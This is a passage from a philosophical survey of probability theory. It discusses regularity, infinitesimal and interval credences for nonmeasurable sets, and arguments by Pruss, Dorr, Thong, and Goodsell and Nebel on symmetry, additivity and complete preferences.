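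Judgments about likelihood support the same verdict, as Koopman's bullet example suggested. In *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, Pruss considers it intuitively correct that a random dart is more likely to hit the exact centre of a target than 0 is to equal 1. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* recounts a related argument by Abner Shimony and John Kemeny. An agent who gives an event probability 0 will accept a bet in which she loses something valuable if the event happens and gains nothing otherwise. Accepting such a bet seems irrational if the event could happen.

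These arguments are weaker than they look. An agent who assigns the event probability 0 is indifferent to the bet, so she may refuse it. She could even adopt a policy of refusing any bet that can only cost her money, without regarding the event as more likely than an impossible one. But if she wants this policy to express a preference, she faces the same comparisons between sets of length 0 as before.

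David Lewis defended regularity by considering how an agent learns. If she learns B, she normally replaces her probability for A with the probability of A and B together, divided by the probability of B. She cannot do this if B has probability 0. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that we can take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The agent can then have a probability for A given B even if B has probability 0.

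Lewis also objected that an agent who begins with probability 0 for a proposition would stubbornly keep it at 0 whatever she learned. Easwaran answers that she can raise it by learning another proposition that had probability 0. If nobody can learn such a proposition, it is not stubborn to leave the probability at 0. Switching to infinitesimals would not help, because evidence with ordinary positive probability can never raise an infinitesimal probability to an ordinary one.

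Easwaran's reply weakens the case for regularity, but basic conditional probabilities still imply the paradox if they are defined for every event given any nonempty event. Pruss (2013), in *The Axiom of Choice in some claims about probabilities*, shows this without using the axiom of choice. An agent with such probabilities has a probability that a particle landed in a set A, given that it landed in a certain orbit. For each orbit, these conditional probabilities form a finitely additive probability on the orbit's subsets, which is all that Pawlikowski's proof requires. Someone who rejects regularity but wants a rule for learning any possible event therefore faces a similar choice between accepting the paradox and accepting that some sets of states do not admit a complete system of conditional probabilities.

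Recovering every intuitive comparison from real-valued credences, conditional or not, is also hard. Thong (2025) considers agents whose comparative confidence depends only on such credences and on relations between the events as sets (*Not staying regular?*). If higher conditional credence also means greater confidence, these assumptions rule out at least one of two particular orderings of the events in a lottery over the whole numbers. Thong finds it at least plausible that a rational agent could hold either ordering.

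### Infinitesimals and the number of states

Regularity conflicts with ordinary probabilities even without nonmeasurable sets. At most two points on the rim can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so only countably many of the rim's uncountably many points can have positive probability, and the rest must have probability 0.

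Defenders of regularity respond by adding infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. The hyperreal numbers contain infinitesimals and obey the same elementary rules of arithmetic as the real numbers. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg constructed a hyperreal probability that covers all subsets of the interval and gives every nonempty one a positive value. For a measurable set, this value differs from the set's length by at most an infinitesimal. The construction uses the axiom of choice, and Pruss's theorem implies that it needs at least some form of that axiom.

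Hájek compares the debate to an arms race. A critic of regularity finds a set of states too large for the hyperreals being used, a defender introduces more hyperreals, and the critic finds an even larger set. Mancosu and Massas prove that no regular probability assigns a value to every set of states if there are at least as many states as available values. Their proof uses an old result of Ernst Zermelo, which says that if we assign a member of a set X to every subset of X, some subset must be assigned the same member as one of its own proper subsets.

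To see why, we start with the empty set and add its value as a member. We then add the value of the new set and continue, collecting all earlier values at each infinite stage. This cannot produce new members of X forever, so a value must eventually repeat. At the first repeat, two sets have the same value, and one contains the other. But a regular, additive probability always gives the larger set a higher value.

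Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, defends hyperreal probabilities against objections of this kind. He holds that we need not fix a system of numbers before we know which events we want to measure. This reply is enough for an agent who faces one spinner or one sphere, since the number of states does not grow while she chooses. These objections also do not bear on Pruss's theorem, which concerns comparisons and assumes nothing about which numbers, if any, represent them.

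### Williamson's coin

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals cannot save regularity. Suppose we toss a fair coin infinitely often. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onward does. The first toss is independent of the others, so p = q/2. But both events are endless series of heads from the same coin, with one starting a toss later. If the starting time makes no difference, p = q. Then p = p/2, so p is 0 and not an infinitesimal, although the coin could land heads every time.

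In *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, Howson (2019) rejects the claim that the two events must have the same probability because they have the same structure. They differ as sets of outcomes, since only one sequence of tosses has heads throughout, but two have heads from the second toss onward, because the first toss may land either way. A regular probability can give each sequence the same infinitesimal value, so that heads from the second toss onward is twice as probable as heads throughout.

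Williamson also imagined a second fair coin, whose first toss coincides with the first coin's second toss. "The second coin always lands heads" seems exactly as likely as "the first coin always lands heads", since the starting time does not matter. It also seems exactly as likely as "the first coin lands heads from its second toss onward", since these two series run in parallel. Each event contains infinitely many joint outcomes of the two coins, so we can no longer object that one event contains one sequence and the other contains two. A defender of regularity has to deny that exchanging tosses of identical coins always preserves probability. This is consistent, but it gives up a natural form of symmetry.

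*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* produces a similar conflict without an infinite series of tosses. Let R be the set containing a point on the rim and the points reached by rotating it one radian (about 57 degrees), two radians, three, and so on. No two of these points coincide. Rotating R by one radian therefore gives every point of R except the first. Regularity and additivity imply that R is strictly more likely than the rotated set, but symmetry implies that they are equally likely.

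R contains its rotated copy, so regularity makes R likelier. But containment cannot explain every difference in probability that regularity requires. We can divide the rim into seven equal arcs, each shorter than a radian, and split R accordingly. No part of R then overlaps its own rotated copy. If every part were as likely as its copy, R would be as likely as its copy too. So regularity requires some part to differ in probability from its copy, though the two share no points. If these probabilities are physical chances, they cannot depend only on laws that treat all directions alike. The sets involved are countable and have length 0, and we can describe them without the axiom of choice.

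DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, argues that a regular agent must also reject Villegas's monotone continuity for fair distributions. On a fair spinner, all points are equally likely. Suppose we remove a point from the centre of an arc and keep halving the arc around it. Each resulting set contains some point, so it is at least as likely as any single point x, but no point belongs to all of the sets. Monotone continuity would then imply that the impossible event is at least as likely as x, which regularity forbids.

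Hájek goes further in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, arguing that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. These objections do not show that a regular ranking is contradictory, and such rankings exist given the axiom of choice. But a rational agent can have good reasons to treat all single points as having probability 0, and Pruss's argument works only if she does not.

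### Fair bets on a doubled sphere

If the Banach–Tarski paradox holds, the obstacle to complete preferences becomes symmetry instead of regularity. In *Betting on paradoxical sets*, Pruss (2015) imagines someone who bets on where a random point will fall on a sphere. If two sets are rotations of each other, she will accept a bet in which she receives three dollars if the point falls in one and pays two dollars if it falls in the other. Each bet looks favourable because the odds seem equal and the prize is larger than the penalty.

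We can apply this to Robinson's pieces A, B, C and D, where B is a rotation of B∪C∪D, and C is a rotation of A∪B∪C. She accepts four deals:

| She receives $3 if the point is in | She pays $2 if the point is in |
|---|---|
| A | A |
| B | B∪C∪D |
| C | A∪B∪C |
| D | D |

Wherever the point falls, she receives three dollars once and pays two dollars twice, so she is certain to lose a dollar. For example, if the point is in A, she receives three dollars on the first deal but pays two dollars on both the first and the third.

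An agent with a finitely additive probability that is not symmetric avoids this loss. Her expected gains from the four deals add up to minus one dollar, so at least one deal has a negative expected gain and she refuses it. By de Finetti's extension theorem, she can assign such a probability to every set on the sphere, which makes her preferences between bets complete. Pruss's inference from the paradox to incomparable bets therefore fails unless rationality requires her to treat a set and its rotations alike, even when their area is undefined.

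She can also satisfy regularity if she uses hyperreal probabilities. We can take the probability of an event to be a family of fractions, one for each finite sample of points, giving the share of that sample that lies in the event. An ultrafilter on the samples specifies which collections of samples count as large, and one probability is greater than another if its fractions are greater on a large collection. We choose the ultrafilter so that, for every point, the samples containing that point form a large collection. If an event contains a point, its share is positive in every sample containing that point, so every nonempty event has positive probability.

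Pruss's argument for gaps therefore needs regularity if the ranking does not exist, and symmetry if it does. As the set R shows, an agent cannot accept both assumptions in full unless she gives up additivity. Someone who accepts only one can escape the dilemma, although which way out is open may depend on whether the axiom of choice is true.

An agent might adopt a weaker symmetry requirement, allowing the probability of a set to change by an infinitesimal when we rotate it. The set R then causes no trouble, since R and its rotated copy can both have infinitesimal probabilities. But Pruss (2013), in *There is no regular approximately invariant finitely additive probability measure*, proves in ZF that no regular probability on all subsets of a ball or cube meets even this weaker requirement for rigid motions. Such a probability would give a ranking that meets the two conditions, so the Banach–Tarski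 paradox would follow. Doubling a smaller ball inside the region would then double its probability while changing it by at most an infinitesimal, so the ball's probability would have to be infinitesimal. Since finitely many such balls can cover the whole region, the region's probability would also have to be infinitesimal.

Pruss proves a related result for rotations around a fixed point. Suppose a particle starts at the centre of a ball and drifts at random, with no direction more likely than another. After some time it has almost certainly left the centre. But if a regular, finitely additive probability is defined on all sets of positions, and rotating a set changes its probability by at most an infinitesimal, then the probability that the particle is exactly at the centre is infinitely close to 1.

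These results are the strongest support for Pruss's conclusion, because the agent cannot respond to them by satisfying regularity in one case and symmetry in the other. They show that no complete assignment of probabilities is regular, additive and approximately symmetric. It does not follow that gaps are the remedy. Robinson's B lies inside one of its own rotations, so even an agent with gaps has reason to compare the two sets, and she may still have to give up some symmetry.

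### Nonmeasurable bets that can be compared

Pruss finds a shorter argument from the paradox to incomplete preferences tempting, but warns that it relies on too broad a principle, namely that equal bets on any two nonmeasurable sets are incommensurable. The argument applies this principle to the nonmeasurable sets whose existence the paradox implies.

Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if the pointer stops at a blessed point, and another pays a dollar if the pointer stops at a blessed point or anywhere in the upper right quarter of the rim. Both winning sets are nonmeasurable, but the second contains the first, so a rational agent plausibly prefers the second ticket.

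Inner and outer measure can also settle a comparison when neither set contains the other. A ticket on the upper right quarter and the blessed points of the lower right quarter is no better than one on half the rim. A ticket on the left half and the blessed points of the upper right quarter is no worse than one on half the rim, so an agent who goes by length should find it at least as good as the first ticket. But neither containment nor inner and outer measure can rank a ticket on all the blessed points against a ticket on all the unblessed ones.

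## Interval probabilities for nonmeasurable events, 2021–2024

Inner and outer measure limit what a bet on a nonmeasurable event can be worth, but they usually leave a range of values open. In 2021, Isaacs and colleagues proposed that a rational agent can take this range as her probability. If an event has inner measure 1/4 and outer measure 1/2, its probability is the interval from 1/4 to 1/2. For an event with a length or an area, the two measures are equal, so the interval is a single number.

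The proposal allows an agent to have an opinion about every set of states and still respect symmetry, because rotating a set changes neither its inner nor its outer measure. It also suggests where her preferences will have gaps. Two critics think its drawbacks are too serious. Thong proved that the resulting comparisons of likelihood violate a basic rule, and Dorr argued that an agent with such intervals could not learn from experience.

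### An interval or nothing

Critics of imprecise probabilities usually compare them with precise ones. Isaacs and colleagues answer that for nonmeasurable events the alternative is no probability at all, which they consider much worse.

Nonmeasurable events differ in ways that matter to a bettor. Thong mentions a set with inner measure 0.25 and outer measure 0.75, and another with inner measure 0 and outer measure 0.0001. A ticket that pays a dollar on the second set is worth at most a hundredth of a cent, so anyone should prefer the same ticket on the first. If neither set has a probability of any kind, we cannot explain this preference by their probabilities.

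Another reason is that an agent may want an opinion about a nonmeasurable set. She need not think about every set of points, but Isaacs and colleagues hold that if she does consider one, she "should not be doomed to failure". Li replies that two features of an opinion can be permissible separately but not together. An agent may be 90% confident that the pointer will stop in the left half of the rim, or 90% confident that it will stop in the right half, but not both. Li argues that, in the same way, she may respect symmetry or assign a probability to Vitali's set, but not both.

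An event that lacks a probability can also leave other events without one. Suppose an agent is certain that a lamp lights exactly when the pointer stops in Vitali's set. Her probability that the lamp lights must then equal her probability for the set, so if she has none for the set, she has none for the lamp. According to Li, Isaacs and colleagues think that even a slight suspicion of such a connection would leave her without a probability for the lamp. Li answers that the connection causes the same trouble as the set itself, so the agent should leave it out of her opinions too. This is easier to accept if she merely dreamt up the connection than if God has told her about it, as in Dorr's lamp case.

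### From intervals to preferences

Two events on the rim of Dorr's spinner show how gaps arise. The narrow event consists of an arc of length 0.1 and the blessed points in a neighbouring arc of length 0.2, so its interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The wide event consists of the blessed points in one half of the rim, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.5. Thong uses these two intervals as an example of events with no straightforward comparison.

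A ticket that pays a dollar if the narrow event occurs is worth between 10 and 30 cents, and the same ticket on the wide event is worth between 0 and 50 cents. The narrow ticket has a higher minimum but a lower maximum, so an agent who has only the intervals to go by has no reason to prefer either. Adding a cent to the narrow ticket raises its range to between 11 and 31 cents, which still lies inside the other range, so she still has no reason to prefer it. By the sweetening test, her preferences are therefore incomplete, and she is not indifferent between the tickets.

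But the intervals do not require a gap in her preferences. She could rank tickets by the midpoints of their intervals, here 20 and 25 cents, and prefer the ticket with the wider interval. This rule ranks every pair of bets with the same prizes. To get gaps, we must also assume that no point in an interval deserves special weight.

### The credal committee

On the usual interpretation, an imprecise opinion is a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a committee. An event's interval runs from the lowest probability that any member gives it to the highest. Isaacs and colleagues reject this interpretation and say that their imprecise credences are "nothing like sets of precise probabilities".

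A committee of probability functions contains more information than its probability intervals, and that extra information affects preferences. In an example Dorr borrows from the statistician Peter Walley, a ball is red, white or blue, and there are three probability functions for its colour. The last column gives the average winnings from a gamble that wins a dollar on red, loses a dollar on white and pays nothing on blue.

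| Function | Red | White | Blue | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 33 cents |
| q | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 33 cents |
| r | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 67 cents |

Suppose Ann's committee consists of p, q and all their mixtures, while Bea's also includes r and its mixtures with the others. Every event has the same interval for both of them; the interval for red, for example, is 1/3 to 2/3. But the gamble is worth 33 cents under all of Ann's functions, so she prefers a sure 40 cents. It is worth more than 40 cents under some but not all of Bea's functions, so she has no preference. An agent who has only intervals for events therefore needs some other way to compare gambles with more than two prizes.

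### Thong's theorem

Thong asks how the intervals rank events by likelihood. If two events have the same interval, they are equally likely, and if one interval lies entirely below another, the first event is less likely. Thong proves that in a solid cube this ranking violates either transitivity or additivity of comparisons.

The proof uses the doubled ball but no numerical probabilities. Suppose the ranking satisfies both rules. Each piece of the ball is as likely as the same piece after a rigid motion, since moving it does not change its interval. Combining the pieces one at a time then makes the ball as likely as two separate copies of itself. The ball is also as likely as either copy alone, so one copy is as likely as both together. By additivity, we can remove that copy from both sides, so the other copy is as likely as the impossible event. As in Thong's proof for numerical probabilities,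 copies of a small cube inside the ball then fill the box, so the box is as likely as the impossible event.

The proof does not assume that the agent can compare every pair of events, so she cannot avoid its conclusion by having incomplete preferences. She could avoid it only by leaving some sets out of the ranking entirely, not even ranking them as equally likely to themselves, but then she would have no probability for them, precise or imprecise. Thong also notes that Thomas Icard has given betting arguments for both transitivity and additivity. Goodsell and Nebel, who prove a related theorem without assuming transitivity, identify additivity as the rule that defenders of the interval view must reject.

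Comparing events by their intervals violates additivity even on the spinner. Some Vitali sets have outer measure 1. Let V be one of them, and let W be a rotated copy that doesn't overlap it. V has the interval from 0 to 1, and so does the union of V and W, because other rotated copies of V lie outside the union. If equal intervals mean equal likelihood, V and the union are equally likely, and additivity then requires W to be as likely as the impossible event. But W also has the interval from 0 to 1, while the impossible event has the interval from 0 to 0.

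An agent who goes by intervals therefore values a ticket on V the same as a ticket on V∪W, even though the second ticket wins in more cases. She could instead treat tickets with equal intervals as incomparable rather than equally good. But then tickets on V and W would also be incomparable, and since W is a rotation of V, she would no longer be treating rotated sets as equally likely. She also cannot always prefer the ticket that wins in more cases while treating rotated sets as equally likely, because on the sphere Robinson's set B∪C∪D contains B and is also a rotation of it.

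The agent can keep both transitivity and additivity by using a committee, a set of probability functions. Thong proves this for the rule that A is at most as probable as B exactly when every function in the set gives A a probability no higher than B's. Comparisons are transitive because each function's numbers are. They are additive because, under each function, adding an event C that overlaps neither A nor B raises both probabilities by the same amount.

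This advantage requires the committee of probability functions to give up symmetry. By Hausdorff's theorem, any member defined on every subset of the sphere must give some set a different probability from a rotated copy. The committee may still give both sets the same interval. If it contains every finitely additive probability that agrees with area, for example, the intervals are exactly those that Isaacs and colleagues propose. But some members give one set the higher probability and others give it to the rotated copy, so the agent does not rank the two by likelihood, whereas the interval view treats them as equally likely.

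### Two spinners

Dorr's objection concerns learning and starts from David Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if an agent knows that the chance, or objective likelihood, of an event is 1/3, her credence, or degree of belief, in that event should be 1/3. The natural extension is that if she knows that the chance is an interval, her credence should be the same interval. Isaacs and colleagues consider this extension plausible, but their argument requires only that following it is always rationally permissible, which Dorr denies.

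In Dorr's story, God has two spinners that look identical. On the ordinary spinner, the lamp lights if the pointer stops in an arc that covers a third of the rim. The strange spinner has the blessed points. God tosses a fair coin to decide which spinner to give the agent. The agent spins it 30 times, and the lamp lights 10 times. Dorr thinks it obvious that she should now be more confident that she has the ordinary spinner, since 10 lights in 30 spins is the most likely result for that spinner.

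The interval view implies otherwise. On the ordinary spinner, each light has chance 1/3 and each dark spin has chance 2/3, so the exact sequence she saw had chance

(1/3)¹⁰ × (2/3)²⁰ = 2²⁰/3³⁰,

which is about 5 in a billion. Such a small number is normally harmless, because a rival hypothesis would also make any particular sequence of 30 spins improbable. On the strange spinner, however, both "light" and "dark" have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. For separate spins, Dorr shows, inner measures multiply and so do outer measures. The chance of the whole sequence therefore runs from 0 all the way to 1.

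We can now calculate the agent's new credence.

- Her initial credence that she has the ordinary spinner and will see this sequence is 1/2 × 2²⁰/3³⁰.
- Her initial credence that she has the strange spinner and will see this sequence runs from 0 to 1/2.
- Her new credence that she has the ordinary spinner is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two.

This fraction is lowest when the second quantity is 1/2:

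(1/2 × 2²⁰/3³⁰) / (1/2 × 2²⁰/3³⁰ + 1/2) = 2²⁰/(2²⁰ + 3³⁰) ≈ 0.000000005.

It reaches its maximum of 1 when the second quantity is 0. A credence that began at exactly 1/2 now ranges from about 5 in a billion to 1. Dorr derives these limits from general rules for adding and multiplying lower and upper credences, so the result does not depend on interpreting intervals as committees.

Any other tally would also have reduced the agent's lower credence that she has the ordinary spinner. After one spin, it is 1/4 if the lamp lights and 2/5 if it stays dark, both below 1/2, and every further spin lowers it again. Dorr assumes that an agent's lower credence in something does not fall when she becomes more confident of it. So no observation could make her more confident that she has the ordinary spinner.

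The effect on her preferences is just as strange. Suppose she is offered a ticket that pays a dollar if she has the ordinary spinner. Before the first spin, she values the ticket at 50 cents and prefers it to a sure 40 cents. After seeing the tally that best fits the ordinary spinner, she no longer prefers the ticket even to a sure cent, because the lowest value she assigns it is now about half a millionth of a cent.

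### Four replies

Dorr often heard the reply, in conversation, that the strange spinner's fairness should be interpreted differently. Perhaps its spins are independent and share a fixed but unknown chance of lighting the lamp. The upper chance that the lamp lights on one spin and stays dark on the next is then 1/4 instead of 1, and it is reached when the fixed chance is 1/2.

This would not preserve the agent's ability to learn. After 29 spins she has seen 10 lights. A fixed chance of 10/29 fits that tally slightly better than 1/3 does, so her lower credence in the ordinary spinner is about 0.498. After the thirtieth spin it returns to exactly 1/2, and it can never go higher, because some fixed chance always fits the tally at least as well as 1/3. Dorr adds that God could supply a series of different strange spinners, each used once, so that there would be no reason to expect a fixed chance.

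The new interpretation also conflicts with symmetry, the original motive for intervals. The upper chance that the first spin lands in V and the second lands outside V is 1/4. Rotating only the second spin's target, so that the pointer must land outside W instead, raises the upper chance to 1. This is because V lies outside W, so a probability function that gives V probability 1 makes both results certain. As Dorr points out, rotating the target for one spin should make no difference, because neither spin affects the other.

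A defender of intervals might say that the agent can become more confident while her lower credence falls. Some theorists connect imprecise credence with vagueness, and hold that an agent is determinately more confident of one event than another only if every function in her committee agrees. Dorr replies that the tally should also make her determinately more confident. If lower credences are not connected even to determinate confidence, it is unclear why anyone interested in what evidence supports should care about them. Redefining them as betting limits does not help, because it seems reasonable to pay much more than 50 cents for the ticket after seeing the tally.

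The agent might also update differently. Some theorists recommend that she discard the probability functions that made her evidence very improbable before updating the rest on it. In this case that makes matters worse. On the remaining functions, the strange spinner was likely to produce exactly the sequence she saw, so her upper credence in the ordinary spinner may drop far below 1/2 as well. Dorr doesn't rule out some better method, but he defends the standard one on the grounds that evidence that follows from both of two hypotheses should not affect the choice between them.

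Finally, she might accept that she should not become more confident. The philosopher James Joyce had defended a similar conclusion about a fair coin and a coin of completely unknown bias, and suggested that an agent may act as if her committee were smaller than it is. Dorr answers that she could just as well act as if she had always expected the strange spinner to produce the sequence she saw. A theory would have to require the first policy and forbid the second, and he sees no basis for this.

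Li questions Dorr's judgment about the tally for another reason. To compare two hypotheses, we need to know how likely the evidence is under each, and there is no such number for the strange spinner. Li traces the judgment to the law of large numbers, under which frequencies settle near chances. That law holds only for measurable events. If Li is right, our confidence in the ordinary spinner shows that we tacitly exclude nonmeasurable hypotheses. That supports leaving them out of inquiry, but does not help someone who includes them and gives them intervals.

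### Neutrons and strong priors

Dorr argues that the problem extends beyond God's spinners to science. Physicists hold that a free neutron has a chance of about one half of decaying within 611 seconds. On a rival hypothesis, its chance of decaying within any finite time is the interval from 0 to 1. This hypothesis is simple, and if interval chances make sense at all, it seems dogmatic to rule it out before observing any neutrons. But if an agent gives it any positive credence, the calculation for the spinners applies, and her lower credence in every competing hypothesis approaches 0 as she observes more neutrons, regardless of the results.

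The strange lamp's interval can be narrower than 0 to 1. Suppose its chance of lighting is between 0.3 and 0.4, while the ordinary lamp's is 1/3. The probability that a spin lights the lamp is then as high as 0.4 for the strange spinner, compared with 1/3 for the ordinary one, and the probability that the lamp stays dark is as high as 0.7, compared with 2/3. Each spin therefore still lowers the agent's lower credence in the ordinary spinner, but more slowly than it would with an interval from 0 to 1.

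A strong initial opinion delays the decline. If the agent begins with credence 0.9999999 in the ordinary spinner, 30 observations will bring her lower credence below 1/3 only if the lamp stays dark at most 23 times. Dorr omits this condition, stating that any series of 30 observations will do so.

| Observations | Lower credence, starting from 0.5 | Lower credence, starting from 0.9999999 |
|---|---|---|
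| 30 spins, 10 lights | 0.000000005 | 0.05 |
| 30 spins, no lights | 0.000005 | 0.98 |
| 42 spins, no lights | 0.00000004 | 0.29 |

The ordinary spinner makes dark spins likelier than light ones, so dark spins are the evidence most favourable to it. Since even 42 dark spins bring the lower credence below 1/3, any other series of 42 spins does too. The mistake therefore affects how fast the lower credence falls, but not the argument about science, which depends only on where it ends up.

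### A weaker link between chance and credence

Dorr keeps Lewis's principle that an agent who knows an event's precise chance must have a credence equal to it, and proposes a weaker extension to intervals. If the agent knows the interval of an event's chance, her credence must lie within that interval but need not span all of it. For example, if she knows that the chance runs from 0.49 to 0.51, she may have any credence in that range, including exactly 0.5.

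For the lamp on the strange spinner, the weaker principle allows every credence from 0 to 1. The agent who settled on 0.4 does not violate it, and the lamp's chance no longer gives her a reason to have a gap. The principle also allows her to learn. For example, if she treats the strange lamp like a fair coin, the tally of 10 lights raises her credence in the ordinary spinner from 0.5 to about 0.85.

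The agent's choice of a number may still seem arbitrary, but Dorr suggests that she can work backwards from her judgments about evidence. Suppose she thinks that the tally should leave her 90% confident that she has the ordinary spinner. Then she must consider the sequence nine times as probable on the ordinary spinner as on the strange one, which makes its probability on the strange one about 0.6 in a billion. Such judgments fall far short of determining all her credences, but Dorr thinks the same is true of everyday inductive reasoning, such as giving simpler hypotheses more credence.

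Isaacs and colleagues also argue from symmetry, without using the link with chance. Dorr rejects this argument because being blessed is a simpler property than lying at a certain angle from a blessed point. Isaacs and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to either critic, although Thong thanks Isaacs and Hájek for comments on his paper.

### Gaps that survive

Both objections concern an agent whose credence in an event includes every value between its inner and outer measure. They do not show that her preferences must be complete, since an agent represented by only two probability functions can have incomplete preferences and still learn.

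Suppose k of the first n spins have lit the lamp. If the agent has the strange spinner, one of her probability functions assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 3) to the lamp lighting on the next spin, and the other assigns (k + 2)/(n + 3). Before the first spin, these probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. A dollar bet on the strange lamp is then worth about 33 cents by one function and about 67 cents by the other, so she has no preference between the bet and a sure 50 cents, or between the bet and a sure 51 cents.

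She spins the unknown spinner 30 times and sees 10 lights. Her credence that it is the ordinary one rises from 0.5 to 0.78 by one function and to 0.87 by the other. Both exceed 0.75, so she prefers a ticket that pays a dollar if the spinner is the ordinary one to a sure 75 cents. If all 30 spins had lit the lamp, both credences would have dropped close to 0. Her comparisons are transitive and additive, by Thong's result about committees. Both functions are compatible with all the facts about length, because every sequence of light and dark spins on the strange spinner has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. By de Finetti's theorem, each function can be extended to every event.

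Dorr doubts that imprecise credence is a single intelligible phenomenon, so he would object to this example. The agent's opinion also faces the objection that made a credence of 0.4 look irrational, because nothing in the story favours a range from 1/3 to 2/3 over any other. If the blessed points form a Vitali set, symmetry would require the set to have probability 0, which neither of her probability functions assigns it.

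## Whether fairness under rotation or completeness should give way, 2023–2025

Isaacs and colleagues compare events through intervals, which keeps symmetry for every set of points but loses additivity of comparisons. Goodsell and Nebel, in a paper published in *Mind* in July 2025, would give up symmetry instead. They also lean towards totality, though one of their theorems gives opponents of totality a better argument than symmetry does.

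### Why symmetry does not support gaps

For the particle emitter, Goodsell and Nebel start from a single relation, X ≻ Y, which means that the particle is more likely to land in X than in Y. They call X and Y equally likely, written X ∼ Y, if both compare in the same way with every other set. This definition works like the sweetening test. If the agent cannot rank X against Y, a set slightly larger than X may be more likely than X but not more likely than Y, in which case X and Y are not equally likely.

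Their first theorem is that symmetry and additivity are inconsistent with nontriviality. Additivity here covers both ≻ and ∼, and nontriviality requires that the whole sphere, Ω, and the empty set, ∅, are not equally likely.

The proof uses Robinson's four pieces, A, B, C and D, where B is a rotation of B∪C∪D and C is a rotation of A∪B∪C. By symmetry, B ∼ B∪C∪D. Adding A to both sides gives A∪B ∼ Ω, and removing A∪B from both sides leaves ∅ ∼ C∪D. Symmetry also gives C ∼ A∪B∪C, and adding D to both sides gives C∪D ∼ Ω. So Ω ∼ ∅, which contradicts nontriviality.

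The proof does not require numerical probabilities, a total ranking or a transitive "likelier than" relation. An agent therefore cannot avoid its result by leaving sets unranked, because symmetry itself requires her to rank B and B∪C∪D as equally likely. If she gives up additivity, she can satisfy symmetry without leaving any sets unranked, because ranking all sets by outer measure, by inner measure or by the midpoint between them is total and symmetric. Goodsell and Nebel conclude that the argument from symmetry to imprecise probability is incomplete, since Isaacs and colleagues give no reason to reject such a ranking.

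The theorem also weakens Williamson's argument against regularity, which relies on symmetry and additivity. Williamson could restrict both principles to measurable events, which are all his argument needs. But Goodsell and Nebel think a defender of regularity would then feel much less pressure to accept the principles.

### Gambles that improve when rotated

Someone who doubts additivity may still have firm views about prizes. Goodsell and Nebel consider the demand that no gamble be better than the same gamble rotated. An agent can meet this demand by being indifferent between the two gambles or by leaving them unranked. Under their version of dominance, one gamble is better than another if it pays more on some set that is not as likely as ∅ and the same everywhere else. They add the weak principle that if a set is as likely as ∅, the rest of the sphere is not.

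These principles conflict too. A dollar ticket on B∪C∪D is no better than its rotation, a ticket on B, so dominance implies that C∪D is as likely as ∅. In the same way, the tickets on C and A∪B∪C imply that A∪B is as likely as ∅. But A∪B is the complement of C∪D, so the principle about complements fails.

A defender of symmetry could reply that C∪D is neither as likely as ∅ nor more likely, and that perhaps an extra dollar on such a set does not make a ticket better. This reply is less plausible if a rotation improves a gamble almost everywhere, and Pruss constructs such a gamble in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*.

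Let the spinner's rotation be √2 degrees. However often we repeat it, no point returns to where it began, so the rim divides into endless chains in which the rotation moves each point to the next. The axiom of choice lets us choose one starting point in each chain. Each point has a number n that counts its steps from its chain's starting point, with negative numbers for points before it. Suppose the gamble pays 50 + 50n/(1 + |n|) cents if the pointer stops at a point with number n. If we add one more turn of √2 degrees before paying, every point moves one step along its chain.

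| Number of the point | Prize in cents | Prize after the extra turn |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16.7 | 25 |
| −1 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 1 | 75 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 87.5 |

The prizes stay between nothing and a dollar, but the extra turn increases the prize wherever the pointer stops. An agent who prefers any gamble that pays more in every state must therefore prefer the rotated gamble. But if she considers the spinner fair, an extra turn should make no difference to her.

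We use the axiom of choice to pick the starting points, as in Vitali's construction. No measurable construction can replace this step, because rotating a measurable gamble leaves its average payoff unchanged, while a gain at every point would raise the average. In Solovay's model, where every set has a length, no gamble gains at every point when rotated.

The construction also needs a better prize and a worse prize for every prize. With only ten prizes, no chain could improve more than nine times in a row. None of the prizes has to be enormous, as the table shows.

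An agent who uses Banach's measure on the rim has complete, symmetric preferences, but she is indifferent between the two gambles even though she is certain to gain something from the extra turn. She assigns probability 0 to the set of starting points, as she does to Vitali's set, and to the set of points with any other number. She is therefore certain that the pointer will stop more than a thousand steps from a starting point, where the extra turn adds less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. Since the same reasoning works for any number of steps, her expected gain is 0.

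Every rotation of the sphere leaves two points, its poles, in place, so the rotated gamble cannot pay more than the original there. Pruss proves that complete preferences can satisfy both symmetry and strict dominance (preferring what pays more in every state) exactly when each rotation, repeated often enough, returns at least one point to its place. Rotations of the sphere meet this condition because of their poles, so Goodsell and Nebel use a slightly stronger principle than strict dominance, that a gamble is better if it pays more at all but two points and the same at those two.

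The stronger principle is hard to reject for someone who accepts strict dominance. If the agent learned that the particle would miss both poles, she would prefer the rotated gamble, and it leaves her no worse off if the particle hits one. Pruss is still reluctant to give up symmetry, and suggests limiting dominance to gambles that someone could actually run. Goodsell and Nebel would abandon symmetry instead, since it also conflicts with additivity. Allowing incomplete preferences doesn't settle the dispute, because dominance requires the agent to prefer the rotated gamble and symmetry forbids that preference.

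### Invariance against totality

Invariance is weaker than symmetry. If X is likelier than Y, it must remain likelier when we rotate both together, but X need not be as likely as its own rotation. An agent can satisfy invariance and additivity by judging one set likelier than another only when it strictly contains the other, because rotating two sets together doesn't change which contains which. Her ranking is then far from complete, since it doesn't compare nonempty sets that do not overlap.

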